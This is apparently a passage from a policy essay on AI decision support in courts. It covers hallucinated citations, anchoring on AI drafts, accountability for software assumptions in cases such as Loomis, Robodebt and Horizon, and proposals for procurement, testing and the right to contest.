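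More recent work suggests that the remaining mistakes are becoming harder to spot. Hicks describes 2026 research by Harvey on AI-written briefs, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. A citation lookup would not catch these mistakes. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) offers a test for software that goes further, comparing individual claims with their sources and sorting them into supported, refuted and not found. Such software could save a lawyer a lot of reading, but it cannot easily detect when a brief omits a good argument.

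### Invented citations in court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI hallucinations. Robert (2026) reported on 23 November, in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, that the database contained 2,334 cases from dozens of countries. Most involve people without lawyers, though Hicks counts more than 800 involving licensed lawyers.

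Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database mainly includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, although in some of the decisions the use of AI was alleged but never confirmed. Most entries concern fake citations, but the database also covers false quotations and misdescribed cases. It omits fake citations that judges missed or chose not to mention.

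The quarterly number of cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By 23 November, Charlotin had found 117 for the fourth. Even so, 2026 accounts for about 60% of all cases so far. The recent figures may rise as Charlotin finds more decisions, and courts may also have stopped writing at length about a familiar problem.

Charlotin thinks the decline is real and credits better AI models and tools. The evidence on models alone is less clear. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that rates of invented citations did not fall steadily across eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. Connecting a model to a legal database may have helped more than improving the model itself. Lawyers may also have learned to look up their citations after reading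 about colleagues who had not.

Charlotin, who has also developed a citation checker, does not consider hallucinations a major problem, because 2,334 is a small number of cases, "all things considered". He is probably right about invented cases, which are rare relative to the number of filings and easy to detect, but the count is poor evidence about the other three errors. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that in October 2026 a federal court dealt with filings whose author had taken legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. A lawyer who finds that every cited case is real may wrongly conclude that no further checking is needed.

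### Two rulings that judges withdrew

Judges have made the same mistakes. In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers in the cases pointed out errors. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had refused to dismiss a lawsuit by shareholders of the drug company CorMedix. His opinion contained false quotations and misstated the outcomes of some cited cases. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. His order named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the law.

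Both judges explained what had happened in letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October. In New Jersey, a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against the judge's policy. In Mississippi, a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search engine, to help draft the order. Both said staff had released the drafts before the usual review.

The letters suggest that the review might have caught the errors, but nobody can test this now. Lawyers who read the published rulings did catch them, which took little work for the court but happened after the rulings had taken effect. Wingate responded by requiring a second person to review every draft and staff to attach printed copies of the cited cases. This should catch false quotations. It would help less when the AI misses a relevant case, because staff print only the cases that the draft cites.

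Relying on the parties to catch errors works only when a party has the knowledge and the motive to object. The winner has little reason to correct a ruling, and someone without a lawyer may not recognise a misdescribed precedent. In a default judgment, the defendant has never responded to the claim, so there may be no one to object. Researchers worked with judges and research attorneys in Los Angeles County on *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). AI could help defendants in these cases by finding defects in the claims against them, but if it misses one, the court's staff are probably the only people left who could notice it.

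### A model and human judges on the same appeal

*Judge AI* (2026), by Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, compared a model directly with judges by repeating experiments that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had run with human judges. In one, 31 US federal judges decided a real appeal from an international war crimes tribunal, with minor changes for the experiment. The researchers varied whether precedent supported the lower court's decision and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. Legally, only precedent should have mattered.

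In an experiment, judges were influenced more by sympathy than by precedent. Posner and Saran gave the same materials to a language model (GPT-4o in the 2025 version of their study), which followed precedent and was not influenced by sympathy. The rewordings of the prompts they tried did not make it behave more like the judges. Its decisions resembled those of law students who had taken part in the same experiment.

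The model applied precedent more accurately than the judges, but that makes it the better judge only on a strict view of the law. The students decided in much the same way as the model, and Posner and Saran point out that most people would not consider students qualified to be judges. Experienced judges may have learned when a rule produces an unjust result, or they may be kinder to people they like. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. It was also small, with 31 judges spread over four versions of the case, or about eight per version.

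The more useful finding for decision support is that the model and the judges erred in different directions, if they erred at all. A draft that stuck closely to precedent might help a judge who felt sorry for a defendant, but it might also lead a judge to overlook a good reason for leniency. Comparing the model with judges who work alone cannot show which would happen more often.

### How a first draft can steer a judge

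A draft judgment can anchor a judge to a whole argument, much as a prosecutor's sentencing request can anchor the length of a prison term. Suppose an AI drafts a judgment against a sacked worker because the claim arrived a week late. The judge checks the dates, finds them correct and signs. The judge might never ask whether the employer had misled the worker about the deadline, because the draft presented the case as a question about dates.

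Two other pressures favor keeping the draft. Confirmation bias, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list in their review of research on judges and jurors, leads people to look for evidence that fits what they already believe. Disagreeing with the draft also takes more work, because the judge has to write new reasons instead of making small edits.

There is still little direct evidence about how AI drafts influence judges. The trials of risk scores offer some reassurance, because judges agreed with a score only about six percentage points more often when they saw it. But a draft may be harder to set aside than a score, because it saves the judge several hours of work.

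A simple experiment could measure how much a draft influences a judge's decision. Researchers would give judges the same file from an employment case that could reasonably go either way. One group would receive an accurate draft for the worker, another an equally accurate draft for the employer, and a third no draft. If 65% of the first group and 50% of the second found for the worker, the choice of draft would have changed the result in about one case in seven. Reliably detecting a gap that large would take about 170 judges in each group, which would be difficult but possible for a large court system.

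### Accurate summaries that mislead

A summary can mislead even when every sentence in it is true. Suppose a judge has to decide how often a father may see his daughter, and an AI reduces a 200-page file to two pages. The summary includes the six visits he missed last year but leaves out that the girl was in hospital for four of them. Each sentence has a correct page reference, so a judge who checked all the references would find nothing wrong.

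This omission is hard to catch because the summary's references lead only to what it includes. To find the missing fact, the judge would have to read pages the summary doesn't cite, and reading all 200 pages would remove most of the benefit of having a summary. Document searches have the same weakness.

Some precautions take less time than reading the whole file. A court could show the summary to both parties and let each add a page about what it omits. The father's lawyer would almost certainly mention the hospital visits. A judge could also ask for two summaries, each making the best case for one parent, and check the file wherever they differ. That would help if the father's summary included the hospital visits, but both summaries could miss a fact hidden in an unclear medical record.

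Software can also direct a reader's attention without replacing the original document. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues had 206 law students work on legal complaints. AI highlighting of the text reduced the time they needed by 30%. Highlighting can also lead readers to overlook something important, but they still have the full text in front of them.

### Are clerks' drafts any different?

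Judges who let clerks write first drafts already face most of these problems. A clerk can misread a case, miss a precedent or frame a dispute in favour of one side, and a judge can anchor on a clerk's draft as easily as on a machine's. Developers can fairly ask why courts should hold software to a higher standard than clerks when nobody publishes clerks' error rates.

In Solovey, Flanagan and Chen's *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, a UK Supreme Court judge said that a judicial assistant might supply an analysis of the cases, "but I will then go to the cases". A judge who used an AI memo in the same way, as a guide to the sources, would catch most misdescribed cases and have a good reply to anyone who objected to the use of AI.

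A clerk has some advantages over a language model. If the clerk has read the whole file, the judge can ask what the draft left out and why. A language model may also answer that question usefully, but someone has to check the answer, because it is more generated text. The judge also learns over a year that a clerk is careful with facts but often gets dates wrong. An update can change how a model behaves, and the judge may not know that last month's experience no longer applies.

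A clerk who tends to overlook arguments from tenants harms tenants in one judge's court, but a model with the same tendency harms tenants across the country if hundreds of judges use it. An appeal court that uses the same model may miss the argument again. Researchers could discover the model's tendency by testing it on old files, but this would help courts only if someone ran the tests and told the judges the results.

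Judges can also use AI to get a second opinion. Few judges would make a clerk spend three days writing a judgment for the other side, but a model can draft one in minutes. Reading the two drafts together might reduce anchoring, provided the judge has not already settled on the first.

The two withdrawn rulings complicate the comparison with clerks, because in both cases a junior member of staff had used the AI. A judge who expected an intern's own research may have checked it for the wrong kinds of mistake, since interns seldom invent quotations. Judges who trust their clerks' drafts therefore need to know which parts a clerk used AI for, so that they can check those passages against the original sources.

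## Who answers for a system's assumptions

A judge who signs a ruling can fairly be blamed for a false quotation in it, because anyone can look up the original. The judge will find it harder to answer for a choice that someone made in designing the software. Suppose a risk tool counts every arrest in the past five years, including those that ended without a charge, and two such arrests raise a defendant's score. If the defendant asks why they should count, the judge may not know that the tool counted them, and the people who decided to count them will probably never appear in court.

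### What giving an account requires

Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences. For an assumption inside a program, a person can carry out that duty only if three conditions hold:

1. They know that the program makes the assumption.
2. They can justify it with reasons that a court could accept.
3. They can change it, or stop others from relying on it.

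Four kinds of people might answer the defendant's question about dropped arrests:

| | Do they know? | Can they justify it? | Can they change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Seldom, unless someone has written it down | Can justify relying on the score, but not the choice behind it | No, but can disregard the score |
| Developer who made the choice | Usually | On technical grounds, but has no authority to decide what a court should count | Only if the employer agrees |
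| Vendor that sells the tool | Yes, if its staff kept records | As above, and it also has a product to defend | Yes, for every customer at once |
| Court administrator who bought it | Only if the contract provides for it | Has public authority, but may not understand the choice | Through local settings, the contract or cancelling it |

Nobody in the table clearly meets all three conditions. The administrator comes closest, because a court can demand the missing information before it buys a tool. A vendor cannot gain the authority to decide which facts should count against a defendant or where "high risk" should begin.

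Language models make the first condition harder to meet. A developer can say which model a court is using, what standing instructions it receives and how it performed in tests, but not exactly why it left, for example, a hospital visit out of a summary. An account of such a system therefore has to be mostly about its testing and the decision to use it.

### A secret score in Wisconsin

In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge referred to the scores and imposed six years in prison and five more under supervision. The vendor, then called Northpointe and now Equivant, would not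 reveal how COMPAS weighted its factors, and Loomis argued that this made the sentence unfair.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that Loomis could check the questionnaire answers and criminal record behind his COMPAS scores. The sentencing judge had also given other reasons and said the sentence would have been the same without the scores. The court ruled that judges may consider such scores but may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required written warnings that the weights were secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population and that some studies had raised questions about its treatment of minorities.

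The right to check the answers is valuable but limited. Loomis could correct a wrong fact, but he could not argue that a correct fact counted too heavily. The warnings are also limited, because a judge told that the weights are secret still doesn't know whether to trust the score a little less or ignore it.

The appeal judges did not understand the tool well either. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and had received few answers. Northpointe, the tool's vendor, had asked to submit a brief, but the court refused, though Abrahamson would have accepted it. The brief was unlikely to be neutral, but Northpointe knew the most about the software, and the court ruled without hearing from it.

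### The vendors' case for secrecy

Vendors argue that they need secrecy to recover what they spend on developing the software. A rival who obtained the weights could copy in a day what took years to develop, and companies might stop investing in such tools. Vendors also say that validation studies already test the results, which they consider what matters, and that defendants could use a published formula to work out which answers would lower their scores.

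The last argument is weak for most risk scores. Defendants cannot change their age or past convictions, even if they know how much each counts, and the Public Safety Assessment's factors and weights are public. It is also unclear whether courts gain much by accepting secrecy. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) found that a formula with only two factors, age and the number of previous convictions, predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS.

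The commercial argument is stronger for complex products such as TrueAllele, the DNA program. In *State v. Pickett*, prosecutors in New Jersey used TrueAllele to link Corey Pickett to a fatal shooting in Jersey City, and the defence asked to examine the source code. Mark Perlin's company, Cybergenetics, offered to let a defence expert read the code under supervision and take handwritten notes, but the expert would have to accept liability of $1 million if secrets leaked. Perlin also thought reading the code would be pointless, because an expert reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to finish its roughly 170,000 lines.

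In 2021, a New Jersey appeal court ordered the prosecution to give Pickett's defence the source code and related documents under a protective order, which would let the defence use the material without publishing it. The court accepted that the company had a legitimate interest in secrecy but thought the order could protect it. Rebecca Wexler had made a similar argument in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), noting that courts use protective orders when businesses sue their direct competitors. A murder defendant is much less likely than a competitor to use a company's trade secrets to compete with it.

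Faults in other programs supported the defence. After a federal judge ordered New York City's laboratory to disclose the code of its own DNA program, a defence expert found that the program dropped some data from its calculations in a way the laboratory had not disclosed. In Queensland, a coding error in STRmix affected the results in 60 cases. Validation studies test a program on samples its testers chose, so they can miss a fault that appears only in unusual samples. New York's laboratory was also a public body, so courts cannot solve the problem of secrecy just by avoiding private vendors.

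Perlin had a point about the 170,000 lines, though. An expert would not read them in order, but even a targeted review takes time and money that many defendants lack. Source code also does not show why someone chose a particular threshold. The defence also needs the developers' design notes and test results, and a chance to run the program with different settings. Such tests could help explain why two DNA programs give different results for the same package.

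### Robodebt and the wrong kind of average

Robodebt was an Australian scheme, begun in 2015, to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It did not advise judges, and its software often calculated debts without anyone checking them. But its main assumption was so simple that one can trace who could have answered for it.

Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. The tax office recorded income only over longer periods, often a whole year, so the software divided the total evenly across the fortnights. Suppose a student earned nothing while claiming benefits for six months, then found a job and earned $26,000 in the other six. The software would average this to $1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights, including those for which the student had correctly reported no income, and calculate a debt. The student would then have to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several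 years old.

Lawyers in the government's social services department advised in 2014 that averaging in this way did not fit the law. From 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that reviewed welfare decisions, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish such decisions, so each ruling helped only one person and the software kept calculating debts for everyone else.

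In November 2019, the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, the judge found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2023, a royal commission, a public inquiry with legal powers, criticised ministers and senior officials.

Two of the three conditions were largely met here, because people somewhere in government knew about the assumption and could change it. Nobody could justify it, but for years nobody with enough power forced the government to try. A right to challenge a decision therefore does little to correct software unless a successful challenge also reaches the people who run it. Publishing Carney's rulings might have helped, because other people with debts could have cited them.

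### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

English law placed a similar burden on people accused on the basis of computer records. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of the Post Office's branches, using an accounting system called Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office could demand the money from the subpostmaster, and it often prosecuted the subpostmaster itself. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon. The software was faulty, and Parliament quashed convictions by statute in May 2024.

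Until 2000, the prosecution had to show that a computer was working properly before using its records. According to Law Gazette, the Post Office had complained that prosecutions might fail over this rule's "technical requirements", and in 1997 the Law Commission recommended repealing it. After the repeal, courts presumed that a computer had worked correctly unless there was evidence that it had not. A subpostmaster could challenge this presumption in theory, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records containing the best evidence of faults.

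The presumption also encourages a mistake much like the prosecutor's fallacy. Suppose an accounting system serves 10,000 branches and each month shows a false shortfall in one branch in 1,000, or ten branches. If five subpostmasters steal money that month, two-thirds of the shortfalls are false, even though the system was right about 99.9% of the branches. Courts see only the branches with shortfalls, so the general reliability of computers is weak evidence that the shortfall in a particular case is real.

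The Ministry of Justice doubts that the presumption caused the scandal. In a statement quoted by BCS, the British professional body for computing, the ministry blamed "deliberate failures to properly interrogate and disclose evidence" and said that changing the presumption could not prevent such failures. Some evidence supports this view. Mayer Brown counts 90 convictions in the 11 years before 1999, most of them after Horizon first came into use in 1996, when the stricter rule still applied. Even under that rule, a Fujitsu engineer could have certified in good faith that the system was working. But the ministry overlooks that a prosecutor who must prove that software works has a reason to ask the supplier about faults. Under the presumption, the Post Office could wait for a subpostmaster to find one.

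The government asked for evidence on reform in January 2025. In the foreword to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), it accepted that the law must "evolve to reflect the world we live in today". But it worried that requiring extra proof would slow down cases, and it suggested treating text messages differently from evidence that software itself generates.

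PROBabLE Futures (2025), a British academic project, replied that the prosecution and its expert witnesses should carry the burden of proof. It proposed three levels of scrutiny, one each for complex probabilistic systems, semi-automated technologies, and regulated devices that follow fixed rules. This would spare courts a long argument about every breathalyser. But Horizon ruined people's lives without using machine learning, so regulation is a better reason for lighter scrutiny than simplicity.

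The presumption was still in force when the House of Lords debated the Victims and Courts Bill on 10 March 2026. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that Lord Beamish, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, called the presumption an "absurdity". He asked the minister to follow this up through the criminal and civil procedure rules, so change may come through court rules instead of an Act. Civil cases matter because the Post Office also sued subpostmasters. One of them, Lee Castleton, went bankrupt after a court ordered him to pay £321,000 in costs in a dispute over about £25,000.

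Courts also depend on their own software. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* mentions a software bug at the courts service of England and Wales that caused evidence to be lost, overwritten or apparently lost, and revelations that the service had covered it up. Court administrators may therefore not give a frank account of a system's faults, even if they have full access to it.

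### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish argued that the nearest human operator may protect the technology and its makers in the same way, despite having had little control over what happened.

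If a judge detains someone because of a risk score that counts arrests where the charges were dropped, the detention is the judge's decision, and the vendor can point out that the judge was free to ignore the score. Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect, and that the policies make faulty systems look legitimate. He proposes that agencies be required to justify using an algorithm, and to show that human oversight of it works, before they adopt it.

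Many judges take the opposite view and want all the responsibility. *Navigating AI in the Judiciary*, by Grossman, Dixon, Goddard and several colleagues, gives guidelines for American judges. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Judges and AI*, their position is that judicial authority belongs only to judges, who must remain fully responsible for their decisions. If responsibility were shared, a judge could blame the software, the vendor could blame the court's settings, and the court could blame the vendor. SCHUFA and the German banks could have left loan applicants in much the same position. If the judge alone is responsible, a defendant knows whose decision to appeal, and the judge has a strong reason to refuse a tool that nobody can explain.

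The argument is right that the judge is fully responsible for the decision, but the judge may still be unable to explain the assumptions behind a score. Vendors and administrators can have a separate duty to answer questions about their choices, just as the manufacturer of a hip implant has to explain why it broke even though the surgeon is responsible for the operation. Judges are also generally immune from being sued over their rulings, so being "fully responsible" mostly means that a higher court may overturn the decision and criticise the reasons. That does not help if the higher court knows no more about the software than the trial judge did.

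Shared software can also hide who is responsible for a policy. Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues argue in *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* (2023) that automating judges' work could centralise power and make policymakers less accountable. They note that England has 3,174 judicial posts. Changing one setting in a program that all those judges used would be much easier than influencing them one by one, and fewer people might notice.

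A judge can therefore answer for the choice to rely on a system if someone else has first explained how it works. If nobody can explain an important assumption, the judge's safest course is to give the output no weight and say so in the ruling. In the example of the dropped arrests, the judge could disregard the score and decide from the defendant's actual record.

### Whom the current rules bind

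The EU's AI Act places duties on both the people who make software and the people who use it. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider has to manage its risks, document how it works and tell users about its limits. The provider must also design it so that a person can oversee it and stay alert to automation bias. These duties could give a court administrator much of the knowledge missing from the table above. For judicial tools, they begin on 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The EU postponed them partly because the technical standards were late. Standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and by October 2026 had published only one relevant standard, on quality management.

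The AI Act Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples of how the high-risk category would apply. If a system extracts facts, finds similar cases and suggests text for the ruling, regulators should assess all the parts together, so that a vendor cannot avoid the rules by describing each part as a minor aid. A tool that compares a judge's finished draft with the case file and lists facts the draft may have missed would be exempt, because it only improves work the judge has already done. The exemption is reasonable, though a judge may take a short list as proof that nothing else is missing.

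The category leaves out a lot of legal software. Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, note that it excludes tools that lawyers or members of the public use to research the law or draft documents. A public website like those in the bankruptcy experiment would probably fall outside it. Gültekin-Várkonyi (2025), in *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems*, notes that software with hand-written rules may not meet the legal definition of AI, although it can affect people just as seriously. A law about AI would probably not have covered Robodebt, which used simple division, or Horizon, which kept accounts.

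The judiciary in England and Wales made its own rules in October 2026, when Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, issued the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The statement covers tools used by judges or on their behalf, and is meant to guide senior judges in their dealings with the courts service and the Ministry of Justice. Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, quotes its central rule that a judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work and "remains fully accountable". Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have web access switched off.

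The statement's approval process is more promising. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that a steering group chaired by the lead AI judge will assess legal, ethical, operational and security issues before a new product or use can go ahead. This group could meet all three conditions for giving an account, because it can question a vendor, has judicial authority to judge the answers, and can refuse a tool. An individual judge can check a summary against the documents but cannot check how a vendor trained the model. The judiciary would strengthen the statement by assigning the check on training to the steering group and publishing the group's assessments.

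Lawyers are responsible for what they put before the court, according to the judiciary's earlier guidance for judges, quoted in Doughty Street Chambers' *Updated Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders*. Witnesses and experts may soon have to declare any use of AI in preparing their statements and reports. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, recommended this in October 2026, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026).

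Judges have no matching duty. Under the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), they do not generally have to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment. The rules differ because a witness's words are evidence, while a judge's reasons are open to inspection in the judgment. But those reasons may not show that an AI summary left something out, in which case the losing party would have no cause to check.

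New guidelines were introduced in Quebec in 2026 after a judgment cited invented cases. The signing judge can answer for that kind of mistake without knowing anything about the software, but a rule about checking citations would not reveal which cases the software searches.

UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, has published guidelines for courts worldwide that cover human oversight, auditing and the right to challenge a system's use. They aren't binding unless a country or court adopts them, but they may be useful to courts that have no other guidelines. A UNESCO survey published in 2024 covered people working in justice systems in 96 countries. Of these, 44% had used AI tools for their work, but only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines or offered training.

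### What the public says it would accept

Surveys suggest that people are more wary of AI in court than in many other places. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey of American adults, 56% called automated risk scores in parole decisions unacceptable and 42% called them acceptable. Kieslich and colleagues cite a German study of 71 possible uses of AI, in which people saw deciding legal cases as high in risk and limited in benefit. But neither question was about a judge who reads an AI summary and then checks the file, so the answers are only a rough guide to views on decision support.

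Opinions may also depend on the procedure around the software. In two experiments, Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia (2022) described legal proceedings to Americans and asked how fair the proceedings seemed. People considered a human judge fairer than an AI judge, but the gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing or gave a decision that people could understand. Their doubts about the AI judge seemed to come more from concerns about its accuracy and thoroughness than from concerns about whether it understood the litigant's point of view.

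Kieslich and colleagues surveyed 488 Germans about two further uses, a chatbot that answers legal questions and a system that proposes a settlement between two sides. Respondents named a wide range of risks and benefits and weighed them against each other. The researchers want risk assessments to include such views, since companies currently make many of these judgments with the help of experts. They have a good case on questions of value, such as how many wrongful detentions are acceptable to prevent a crime. But public opinion cannot establish whether a DNA threshold is sound, and a system that most people support may still treat an unpopular defendant unfairly.

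### Judicial control of procurement

Judges have the most influence over software before a court buys it. A contract could let the court inspect the design records, test each new version before judges use it, and disclose relevant material to a defendant under a protective order. After the purchase, the vendor has little reason to agree to such terms. Canada's Action Committee, which advises that country's courts on modernisation, has issued guidance to help them decide whether and how to use AI.

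Control of a system is less clear when a ministry pays for it. In December 2025 a British minister, asked about AI in the courts, said that "the independent judiciary have their own procedures and policies" (Parallel Parliament, *Courts*, 2025). But the Ministry of Justice has since announced a trial of AI assistants for Crown Court judges. The assistants will analyse case material, do legal research and identify cases ready for trial, according to a second article titled *England*, in Scottish Legal News. A ministry under pressure to reduce a backlog may prefer a tool that marks cases as ready slightly too soon. The judges' steering group should therefore be able to reject the ministry's settings as well as its choice of product.

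Judges may lack the technical knowledge to do this well, and a committee of enthusiasts might approve too much. The group would need its own engineers and statisticians and at least one member who represents defendants.

### A published record of assumptions

For each system, a court could publish a short record of the choices that affect decisions. An entry for the imaginary risk tool might look like this:

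| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What does the tool assume? | An arrest in the past five years counts even if the police brought no charge |
| Why? | It slightly improved prediction in the vendor's data |
| What is the main objection? | People in heavily policed areas have more such arrests |
| What happens without it? | 6% of defendants move to a lower risk category |
| Who approved it, and when? | The county's pretrial committee, March 2026 |
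| Who can change it? | The same committee, on request from any party |

A judge could read this record in a minute, and a defence lawyer could use it at a hearing. The fourth row is especially useful because it shows whether the assumption is worth arguing about. The record also names a body the defendant can question, which was missing in *Loomis*.

Gültekin-Várkonyi's questionnaire, designed to help providers and users of legal AI assess its risks and benefits, could be a starting point. Publishing the answers would be more useful than keeping them private. Developers will overlook assumptions that seem obvious to them, so people who know the cases need to review the answers. The officials behind Robodebt, for example, might have written "income averaged over the year" without mentioning people who worked for only part of it.

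For a language model, the record could include the version, the standing instructions, the databases it searches and the results of tests on old files. It should also show when any of these change.

### Independent testing

Someone independent of both the seller and the buyer should test the system before a court relies on it. Lawyers should write the expected answers, because in the bankruptcy experiment they were often absent from testing or unable to change its outcome. The tests should focus on cases where a mistake would do the most harm and cases that differ from the developer's examples. Testing Robodebt on a single fictional student who worked for half the year would have exposed the problem.

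Testing has to continue after the court starts using the software. A court could run 200 old files through each new version and compare the results with the previous version's. If 15 recommendations changed, a lawyer could read those 15 files before any judge saw the new version. This would catch sudden changes, but not a fault that both versions shared.

Vendors may object to the cost of testing, and small companies would find it hardest to pay. Several courts could share a testing body and its results. Publishing the failures matters most, since vendors already have an incentive to publish their successes.

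### A right to contest

A person can challenge the use of a system only after learning that it was used. The AI Act includes a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in certain decisions with serious effects. The explanation would help a defendant more if it came before the judge decided, when it could still affect the outcome.

The case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, shows why an explanation needs to include some numbers. Despite his strong record of rehabilitation, the parole board denied him release after he received a high COMPAS score. He noticed that an official had answered one of the questions about him wrongly, but because the weights were secret, he could not show how much that answer had raised the score. A rule letting him have the tool rerun with the correct answer would have settled the question within minutes, without revealing any of the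 company's formula.

Such reruns should also be available for testing assumptions. A defence lawyer could ask for the risk score without dropped arrests, or for the DNA result with a different number of contributors. A court could limit the requests to a handful so that nobody can use them to reconstruct the program. If the result hardly changes, the lawyer can turn to another argument. If leaving out the dropped arrests moves a defendant from high risk to low, the judge has to decide whether those arrests should count, and give reasons that a higher court can review.

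One successful challenge should also prompt a check of earlier cases. When a judge finds a fault in shared software, the court could notify the body that approved it. That body would then have to publish a response and identify other people the fault may have affected. Many of them will have no lawyer and no reason to suspect a mistake, so the court, not the defendant, should be responsible for finding them.
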